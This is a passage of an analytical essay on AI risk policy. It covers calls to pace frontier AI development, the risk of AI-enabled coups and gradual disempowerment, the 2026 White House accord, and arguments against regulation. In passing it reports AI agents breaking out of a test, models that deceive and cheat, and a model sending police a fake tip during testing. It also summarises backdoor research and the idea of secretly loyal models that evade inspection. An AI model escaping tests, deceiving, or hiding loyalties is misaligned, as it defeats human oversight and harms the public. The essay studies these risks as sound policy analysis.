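People who accept the premises want very different things. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt to frontier development. Extra care by one company would not satisfy them, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes clear. Their position depends on a strong version of the second premise, that developers are not on course to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. Others could support a halt for different reasons, such as fear of misuse.

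The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence specifically. A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 also calls for a ban on superintelligence, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

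The second condition goes beyond loss of control, because superintelligence would remain illegal until the public wanted it, even if scientists agreed that it was safe. This fits the signatories' reasons, which included mass unemployment and lost freedom as well as the erosion of human control, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). A ban on superintelligence alone would let companies keep building any less capable AI, so regulators would have to recognise the threshold before a company crossed it.

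Hinton and Bengio both signed, though they otherwise lean more toward precaution under public oversight than toward a permanent ban. Hinton recently warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, Common Dreams reports. The Safety Report that Bengio chairs recommends no policies, but it describes the dilemma that precaution is meant to address: governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The case for adopting a measure early is stronger when the measure is easy to reverse.

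### The companies' case for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures a few days later. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but they did not ask for a pause. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reproduces the text.

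The signatories' reason was that any company or country that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose two laboratories would both rather slow down together than race each other. Each still does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gains ground if the other slows down and avoids falling behind if the other races. So both race. An agreement can solve the problem only if each laboratory can check that the other is keeping to it, which is why the letter was about tools.

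In September, Amodei went further and said that companies must slow the improvement of their models. His reasons were the growing use of AI to build AI and the Hugging Face incident. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that the evaluators could verify what the companies do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where there are legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

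Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of a 2023 pause might answer that governments could have used the time to set up the institutions that Amodei's second and third steps now require.

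Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's two concerns, since self-improvement happens inside a company and the Hugging Face attack began in a test.

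In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei never explains why he believes companies can build it safely, or why he would notice if he were wrong. He also says that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If so, evaluator access, which was supposed to make the other steps verifiable, is already weaker than promised.

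### Surrendering authority or losing the ability to use it

In November 2026 the heads of the leading companies argued publicly about whether people might hand authority over society to AI. Altman spoke first, saying on 18 November that people should not willingly let AI decide humanity's direction, however capable it becomes. He also said that curing cancer in exchange for losing all agency and control was "a terrible sales pitch".

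Four days later, Wang posted that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He criticised colleagues who assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is building it safely. The next day he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and credited Meta with delaying its Muse model, in a post that ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces. The statistician Will Fithian noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it.

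Amodei's post of 25 November answered an Axios report that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually need to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he said that AI may increasingly carry out whole tasks, such as driving cars or designing drugs, but that democratic processes should still decide how people are governed, even if AI would make those decisions faster or better.

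The distinction deals better with people giving up authority than with people losing the ability to use it. Building the next model is a task, and nobody votes on it, but a system that did it without supervision could leave voters unable to decide anything. Amodei partly accepts this. He wrote that "we may want limits" on self-improvement and that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build frontier models fully autonomously, though he did not say where the limit should be. A promise never to surrender authority is a matter for politics and law, but keeping the ability to exercise it also requires technical control, so people who put loss of control first don't find such promises reassuring.

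### Timing, motives and incumbents

Many researchers doubt that superintelligence is close. In response to Wang, the computer scientist Yann LeCun cited the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots and said current systems still fail at many tasks children can handle. In Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), the Brazilian researcher Fabro Steibel considers superintelligence still fiction, while Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment testing for Claude, puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next decade above 10%.

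The usual reply is that preparation takes time too. If an international agreement takes ten years to negotiate and superintelligence is fifteen years away, governments must start within five years. But distant dates weaken the case for a slowdown now, and Amodei's remark about bacteria supports the sceptics, because time gained too early may be wasted. Some rules are worth having whether superintelligence is near or distant. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, considers enforceable rules more important than predicting dates, and his company is drafting a code that would forbid AI systems to resist shutdown or evade oversight.

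Others distrust the people giving the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti, who covers the industry, judged the concern at Anthropic to be sincere, though the company still has a conflict of interest. It told investors that each Claude model directly accelerates the development of the next, which is the process Amodei wants to limit. But people with no AI products to sell share the companies' view of the danger, so the conflict of interest is a better reason to distrust the companies' proposed solution than their warnings. The companies have asked for a slower pace that they would help to set, whereas Fithian wants them to stop training new frontier models immediately and wants democratic governments to set the agenda.

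A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto considers Anthropic and OpenAI dominant at the frontier and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice commercial advantage. He has defended a California safety law by arguing that it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but according to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them the burden of compliance.

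How much a slowdown would help incumbents depends on what governments limit. If they limit how fast every company may improve its models, the leaders keep their lead. If they cap each company's capabilities until it meets a safety standard, the leaders have to wait at the cap while their rivals catch up. The cap is fairer to competitors, but it would bring more companies close to dangerous capability, and evaluators would have to watch all of them.

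## The case that concentrated power is the central danger

Suppose a slowdown gives developers enough time to learn how to make very capable AI systems do exactly what their owners intend. Such systems would carry out a dictator's orders as reliably as a hospital's. People who see concentrated power as the central danger therefore don't think technical control would remove it. Technical control could even increase the danger, because someone who wants to seize power would find an obedient system much more useful than an unreliable one.

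Some heads of AI companies say they share this worry. The Western Journal's *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way* reports a series of posts from September 2026 in which Altman named two dangers: losing control of the future to AI, and "too much concentration of power". Amodei has said he is uncomfortable that so much power has gathered in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Gupta's *AI power concentrated in too few hands 'almost by accident'*. LeCun considers the risk of an AI takeover overblown. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he calls centralised control of AI the biggest danger, because AI will stand between people and all the information they receive. Others worry more about armies and governments.

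### What rulers need other people for

In August 1991, hard-liners in the Soviet leadership sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take power. The coup collapsed within days, partly because people the plotters depended on refused to help. Officers of an elite KGB unit, for example, would not storm the Russian parliament building.

Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI. In *These Parchment Barriers*, a post that he says reflects only his own views, he writes that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and taxpayers to fund them. He considers this dependence a weakness of all political power. AI may remove it. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, software could replace officials, and the state could collect its revenue from data centres. The public would then have little left to bargain with.

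This history is simplified, since many regimes have ruled brutally with the willing help of a minority. But even those regimes had to keep that minority's support.

### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use AI to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world could handle the arrival of very advanced AI.

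The most direct route to concentrated power is through AI workforces. A president who wants to ignore an election result today needs thousands of people to cooperate, and any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems replace those people and obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, the president no longer needs anyone's agreement. Nobody has to be planning a coup when the replacement begins. A government might automate its offices to save money, and its army because a rival is doing the same. Each step could be reasonable on its own and still reduce the number of people whose refusal would matter.

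Another route is secret loyalty. The head of an AI project, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to work normally for everyone until a critical moment, then serve one person. Armies and ministries would buy the model, test it and find nothing wrong. The danger grows once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, because a disloyal model could train the next one to have the same loyalty, and one act of sabotage might then affect every later generation.

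Experiments provide some evidence that hidden behaviour of this general kind is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But the researchers had deliberately installed a simple trigger. It would be much harder to build a model that could detect the right moment for a coup and keep its loyalty hidden from determined investigators.

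Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the best systems. Companies use new models internally before they release them. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a project that is a few months ahead could end up with far more capable systems than its rivals. Someone inside that project might direct millions of copies of a system that surpasses human experts at hacking, weapons design, persuasion and political strategy, while courts, newspapers and rival companies have only older models. That person could use this advantage to gather more power until nobody could stop them.

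The routes can support one another. A person with exclusive access could use it to plant secret loyalties, then wait until an army automates. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, look for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical functions from more than one supplier.

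Nobody has attempted an AI-enabled coup, and armies still depend on people. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption applies here too, since a country that takes decades to automate its army has time to notice the danger. The point is less reassuring about exclusive access to AI systems, because a company could exploit that access before most organisations had adopted AI.

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the probability that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve alignment. The figure mixes gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is no firmer than the extinction estimates that critics of longtermism reject.

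Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company's own head come to about 8%, mainly because the company's government could see the threat coming and has the means to stop it. If that is right, transferring AI companies to the state, as some ownership proposals would, might move power toward the people most able to abuse it.

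### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of human influence that, unlike a coup, need not happen at a particular time or benefit anyone in particular. They think the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

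Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers could lose their influence over businesses and government without any single transformative advance in AI, and that current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this. It could begin with a company that replaces its staff because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink as a share of income across the economy, businesses would pay less attention to what workers want to buy. The government would collect more of its taxes from AI companies and less from workers, and would become more attentive to the companies. The companies could then lobby for rules that speed up automation, and AI-written media could make all this seem normal. Each of these changes would make the others harder to resist.

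As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, people could become disempowered in relative terms, where they might live comfortably but have less and less say over what happens, or in absolute terms, where they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a version of absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from every job worth paying for and they can't afford food and shelter. The remedies it proposes mostly apply after AI has been developed, and concern how society adopts it and whether people's economic needs are met.

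A country that automates its economy could tax the profits and pay everyone an income, and voters would presumably demand it. But the payments would come from a government that no longer needed the recipients' work or taxes. People could still vote, so whether the payments continued would depend largely on how well elections work when voters have no economic bargaining power. Political scientists have argued for decades over the similar question of whether governments that live on oil revenue become less answerable to their citizens, and they have not settled it.

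*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't fit neatly into a case about concentrated power, because power might end up with nobody. Shareholders might become rich and still be unable to change course, since a company that keeps slow human managers loses to one that doesn't. An accountability law that looks for a culprit would have trouble finding one. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways to measure and strengthen people's influence, and for limits on AI's. They admit that this would take international coordination and much new research.

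The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh had already included such slow disasters in the theory of existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she says that most writers assume a decisive risk, in which superintelligent AI causes a sudden catastrophe. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom a true existential catastrophe must be the decisive moment at which humanity failed. Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which smaller harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy build up until they pass a critical threshold.

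Suppose fabricated evidence has weakened a country's courts, automated surveillance has frightened its opposition, and job losses have emptied its treasury. Then a cyberattack cuts off the power. A healthy country would recover within weeks, but this one has lost the institutions that would organise the recovery. An investigator who looked only for the decisive event would blame the cyberattack, although the same attack would have done little damage ten years earlier.

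If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, so the usual division between the two doesn't hold. The theory resembles the long route to collapse that Loi and colleagues accuse longtermists of neglecting. It is also hard to test, because almost any social problem could contribute to an eventual collapse. Without an estimate of the threshold, a government can't use the theory to decide which problem to deal with first.

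Another weak point, according to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. But a society in serious trouble may stop investing in data centres, and angry voters may ban things. The gradual scenarios depend on the damage staying mild or confusing enough that nobody interrupts AI progress for a long time.

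### Two requirements for a good outcome

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, fears both loss of control and what could follow if companies keep control. He explained why in an interview that Epoch TV aired on 24 September 2026. *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) quotes him as saying that even if the companies kept control of their superintelligences, the result would be "the most insane concentration of power in a tiny group of people" in history. He thinks whoever controlled such systems could control the country.

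He had held this view for some time. *AI 2027*, a scenario his team published in 2025, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI and other global problems. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest AIs. About ten minds would then decide almost everything, and whoever set their values would not need anyone else.

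Kokotajlo's argument treats technical control and accountability as separate requirements, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Controllers are accountable | Controllers are not accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Systems are controllable | Voters, courts and regulators can correct the way people use AI | A small group uses obedient AI to entrench its power |
| Systems are not controllable | A legitimate government loses control despite its oversight | An unchecked group loses control of systems that nobody else could inspect |

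Only the top-left cell is a good outcome. Accountability still makes some difference in the bottom row, since a government under outside scrutiny is more likely to notice trouble while it can still contain it. Accountability no longer helps once the loss of control is permanent, because the controllers then have no control to answer for. Gradual disempowerment is again hard to place, because every system may follow its instructions while competition determines what those instructions are.

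In a simple model, the grid also shows how to choose between the two concerns. Let *t* be the chance that people keep technical control, and *a* the chance that the controllers are accountable if they do. The chance of a good outcome is then *t* × *a*. If *t* starts at 0.9 and *a* at 0.5, that chance is 0.45.

| Starting point | Good outcome now | After adding 0.1 to technical control | After adding 0.1 to accountability |
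|---|---|---|---|
| *t* = 0.9, *a* = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| *t* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

With the first set of numbers, the next bit of effort should go to accountability, and with the second, to technical control. In general, improving the lower chance helps more. So two people can agree that both things are necessary and still disagree about priorities. Someone as pessimistic about alignment as Yudkowsky might put *t* at 0.05, and then adding 0.1 to accountability would raise the chance of a good outcome by only half a percentage point.

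Published guesses don't settle the matter. If there is a 23% chance that a tiny group takes over after developers solve alignment, then *a* is at most 0.77. Hinton's 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity would put *t* at no more than 0.8 to 0.9. At those upper limits, adding 0.1 to accountability gains 0.08 to 0.09, and adding 0.1 to technical control gains 0.077. That difference is small, and it means very little because the two guesses are about different questions.

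The model assumes that an extra 0.1 costs the same on either side. In the first row of the table, technical control should still come first if a given budget would raise it by more than 1.8 times as much as it would raise the other side (0.9 ÷ 0.5). Nobody knows how much an extra 0.1 costs on either side.

It also makes a more important assumption, that all three bad outcomes are equally bad. Suppose that permanent loss of control is worth 0, the good outcome is worth 1, and rule by an unaccountable group is worth 0.5, because people survive and might one day regain their freedom. If the probability of technical control is 0.9 and the probability of accountability is 0.5, the expected value is 0.675. Adding 0.1 to accountability raises it to 0.72, but adding 0.1 to technical control raises it to 0.75, so technical control becomes the priority. This holds whenever unaccountable rule is worth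 more than about 0.29. People who put loss of control first often believe that a dictatorship leaves some chance of recovery, which is their argument from irreversibility. People who put concentrated power first reply that a dictatorship might be just as permanent if its soldiers can't defect and its police never tire.

Lastly, the model assumes that work on accountability doesn't affect technical control, or the reverse, which is doubtful. A group that used AI to seize a country would have to put its AI systems in charge of the army and the bureaucracy and remove the people who could have checked them. If the systems were even slightly misaligned, the group would have already given them most of what they needed to take over. Accountability therefore protects technical control. But better technical control can weaken accountability, because it makes possible the obedient AI workforces described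 in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Training models to refuse illegal orders might reduce that second problem. Such a model would be a little like the officers in Moscow. But it would need to judge what is illegal during a constitutional crisis, and people who fear loss of control are uneasy about systems that overrule their operators. The training also protects nobody if the person giving the orders can have it reversed, so several independent parties would need to be able to check what a model will refuse and whether anyone has altered it.

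### When protection against one danger increases the other

Many policies reduce both dangers, or at least worsen neither. The hard cases are policies that determine how many people can build or use the most capable systems.

| Measure | Likely effect on loss of control | Likely effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| License only a few developers | Reduces it, because inspectors have fewer companies to watch and the companies can agree on a pace more easily | Increases it, because the licence holders face fewer competitors |
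| Keep weights and methods secret | Reduces it, because careless developers can't copy them | Increases it, because outsiders can't search for secret loyalties or know what the leaders have |
| Merge frontier work into one national project | Reduces it, because domestic companies stop racing | Increases it, because a head of government may gain exclusive access |
| Release weights openly | Increases it, because nobody can recall the model or stop people from removing its safeguards | Reduces it, because no company can withdraw access |

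These effects are tendencies, and any of them might not occur. A national project might provoke a rival country to race harder. Secrecy could also increase the risk of loss of control if it kept out a researcher who would have spotted a flaw.

Open release may disperse less power than its supporters hope. Anyone can download published weights, but running a model takes chips. A company with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of the same model as a university with a thousand of the same chips. A company can also publish last year's model and keep this year's to itself. Open weights still protect people from losing access to a model and let outsiders examine it for themselves.

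Anthropic faced a version of this conflict when it delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at hacking. The company planned to use the time to find and fix flaws in critical systems. This was a sensible precaution, since a wide release would have given attackers the model too, but it also meant that a private company was deciding who would benefit from the model first. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* points out that defenders will need models at least as good as the attackers', and that both sides may have to keep paying for the best ones available. The essay predicts that this will make Anthropic and OpenAI more dominant, though it says other companies may catch up if progress slows.

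An institution can have access to an AI system without possessing its weights. Hadshar, in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi, another host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested making sure that several branches of government have the best AI systems. A parliament could use a frontier model to examine what ministers were doing, and a court could use one to check evidence, without either being able to copy the model or remove its safeguards. This would keep the number of developers small while spreading the benefits of what they build. It would work only if the developer, or a president who controlled the developer, couldn't switch off the parliament's access during a dispute. A legal right to access and a second supplier would both help.

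Kokotajlo's proposal aims to address both dangers by slowing AI development. He told Epoch TV that the larger companies should have to slow down and move resources from autonomous AI development to serving customers and medical research. He expects this to slow China too, because he thinks its progress depends a lot on America's. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, his team's scenario of how things should go, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the plan as replacing a race with about a decade of slower, more transparent development, during which researchers solve alignment and governments spread the technology's power more widely.

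Unlike a secret central project, the agreement would be transparent. Having only a few leading developers is less dangerous if outsiders can see what they have and how they use it. But the agreement would need inspectors with authority over the largest computing centres in both countries, and the governments in charge of those inspectors would know more about frontier AI than anyone else. Legislatures and courts would need to secure the power to limit that authority before those governments had systems that made them hard to refuse.

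## The case against new rules of either kind

Opponents of new rules object that plans to make AI companies answer for their products, to slow them down or to spread their power usually give more authority to the state, which already has police, prisons and an army. They think a government with power over AI is likely to abuse it, and that regulators tend to end up serving the companies they regulate. They add that delay helps China, and that courts can already make companies pay for the harm they do. Not everyone who makes one of these arguments accepts the others.

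### Thierer's argument against government control

Adam Thierer wrote *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets. That June, Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly discussed acquiring shares or a cut of the profits. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and the milder arrangements "soft". He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets.

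Thierer first argues that nobody can tell in advance which companies or technical methods will succeed, and that markets reveal this by letting many people try. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to decide which companies and methods to support, and Thierer expects them to protect what already exists.

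He also warns of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it is supposed to regulate. The economist Alfred Kahn explained in 1971 how this can happen without corruption. An agency responsible for an industry's performance needs the industry's companies to stay healthy, so it gradually confuses their interests with the public's. Kahn later ran the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and prices, and helped to abolish it because he found it so thoroughly captured.

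Thierer worries most about speech, since AI systems increasingly supply people with information. He points out that Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and jokes about Trump. The government has also used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials with similar power over an AI company could pressure it to change its models' answers.

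Thierer accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry. He links to Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay as a more sensible approach, which puts him closer to part of the accountability camp than the title of his piece suggests.

### Sacks on the fusion of state and company

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's AI czar until spring 2026, still advises the president on technology. In June he said he could almost support Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax", because AI executives had repeatedly predicted huge job losses, which Sacks doesn't expect (Fortune, 2026). But he warned that nationalisation would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward".

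Many American conservatives oppose a central bank digital currency because they fear the government could use it to monitor people. Sacks thinks they should fear a "Central Government AI" more, because it would also have power over information and decisions. His concern is similar to the worry that an elected leader might team up with an AI company to seize power.

In November, after Democrats won the midterm elections, Sacks extended his warning about ownership to regulation as well. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan article, quotes him predicting on a podcast that Democrats will propose a federal department whose approval frontier models would need. He expects its regulators to demand changes in the name of fighting disinformation. He said the result would be "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged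 by superintelligence".

Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, campaigned for such an agency, with the power to inspect laboratories, block releases and order a shutdown. Whether it could censor models would depend largely on the law that created it. Carr could threaten broadcasters because their licences depend on a vague standard, "the public interest". A law would give officials much less scope to censor if it let the agency block a model only for specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and let the company appeal to a court.

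### What the White House offers instead

The Trump administration's main reason for avoiding new rules is competition with China. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated winning the AI race as essential to national security and the economy, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. By then Trump had repealed his predecessor's order on AI risks, and his administration has dropped requirements for developers to share safety test results with the government. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at blocking state AI laws.

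The administration relies on the threat of lawsuits for safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Sacks made the same argument that month in reply to Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down but should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He wrote that they already face enormous product-liability claims if their models enable a serious cyberattack, and that customers prefer predictable models anyway. He suspected them of wanting an approval process that would replace liability.

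That suspicion has a precedent in medical devices. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot sue a device's maker under state law if the Food and Drug Administration approved the device under its strictest procedure and the maker met the agency's requirements. An approval regime for AI could protect developers in the same way, unless Congress wrote into the law that approval is no defence against a lawsuit.

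The administration's other substitute for rules is a set of promises by the companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is 308 words long, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its substance. On 3 December the companies and the White House set dates for the accord's four layers, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

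| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
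| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and according to its text, it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or specify how to test a model. The companies are to work out standards together at regular meetings.

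The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the text, which gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order therefore renames the technology without giving its makers any new duties. It also means official documents use "super intelligence" for systems that are nowhere near superhuman.

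On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play. It will also examine how companies report breaches and other incidents. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing, the task force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm. It said it would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", but Stanciuc's account mentions no specific penalty.

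The four layers resemble the way large American companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Clayton will know that system well as a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. But public companies have to follow published accounting standards, and after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. AI companies have agreed to a similar structure without the standards, inspections and criminal penalties that make it enforceable.

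The choice of auditor is a weak point. In his September post, Sacks told the AI companies to stop pretending that METR, which evaluates frontier models, is independent, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If that is a good objection to METR, it is also a reason to worry about an auditor that each company chooses.

The accord may still have some legal force. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that existing law against unfair and deceptive trade practices could be used to hold AI companies accountable. A company that publicly promised controls and never introduced them might therefore face a case for deception. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman is one of the task force's leaders, would have to bring the case, so much would depend on how strict the administration wanted to be.

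### How far the precedents reach

The administration itself supplied the best recent evidence for Thierer's fear of state power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it cut off everyone. According to Freedom Bunker, the company says it had about 90 minutes' warning and no specific explanation.

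In *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) cite this episode in their own case against government stakes in AI companies. They object that the state would be regulator, shareholder and policymaker at once. The government's stakes in General Motors and Chrysler after the 2008 financial crisis led to political lobbying over which dealerships and factories to close.

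But Commerce shut out Anthropic's customers without a new AI law, by using its existing power over export controls. If Congress passes nothing, officials keep such powers, their influence over government contracts and their ability to apply informal pressure, and companies can't know what will prompt officials to use them. Huddleston and DeHaven see this problem and want Congress to limit the existing powers. That would also take a new law, though one that binds officials instead of companies. Thierer ends his essay with Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, which contrasts arbitrary government with government by rules announced in advance. By that test, a published safety standard that every developer must meet is less objectionable than an order that takes effect in 90 minutes.

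People who want regulation have a related complaint. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. The signatories said that the public must be able to oversee the government's review, a point Thierer could agree with.

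The airline precedent is also narrower than it looks, because Kahn's history counts strongly against letting a government decide who may compete but less strongly against making every competitor pass the same safety test. Congress abolished the board that set fares and routes but kept the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they may carry passengers. Capture is a danger there too. The agency had delegated much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing before two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. But Congress responded by tightening the agency's oversight, and few people concluded that nobody should inspect aircraft.

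The opponents also disagree about the industry they want to protect. Thierer describes AI as vibrantly competitive, while Sacks says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier. If Sacks is right, there is less of the market discovery that Thierer values. As Sacks says, a duopoly is also a reason to stop the two leaders from writing the rules. Yet the accord calls for them to set standards with four other large companies, and it excludes smaller firms from that work.

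Some critics doubt that the opposition is sincere. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick says that investors who were furious about Biden's mild, mostly voluntary AI policies have been silent while Trump asks for part-ownership of AI companies. This criticism is unfair to Thierer and the Cato authors, who object to Trump's plans as well as Sanders's. It fits some investors better, though Sacks, at least, warned against nationalisation while Trump was considering stakes.

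### Whether rules would help China

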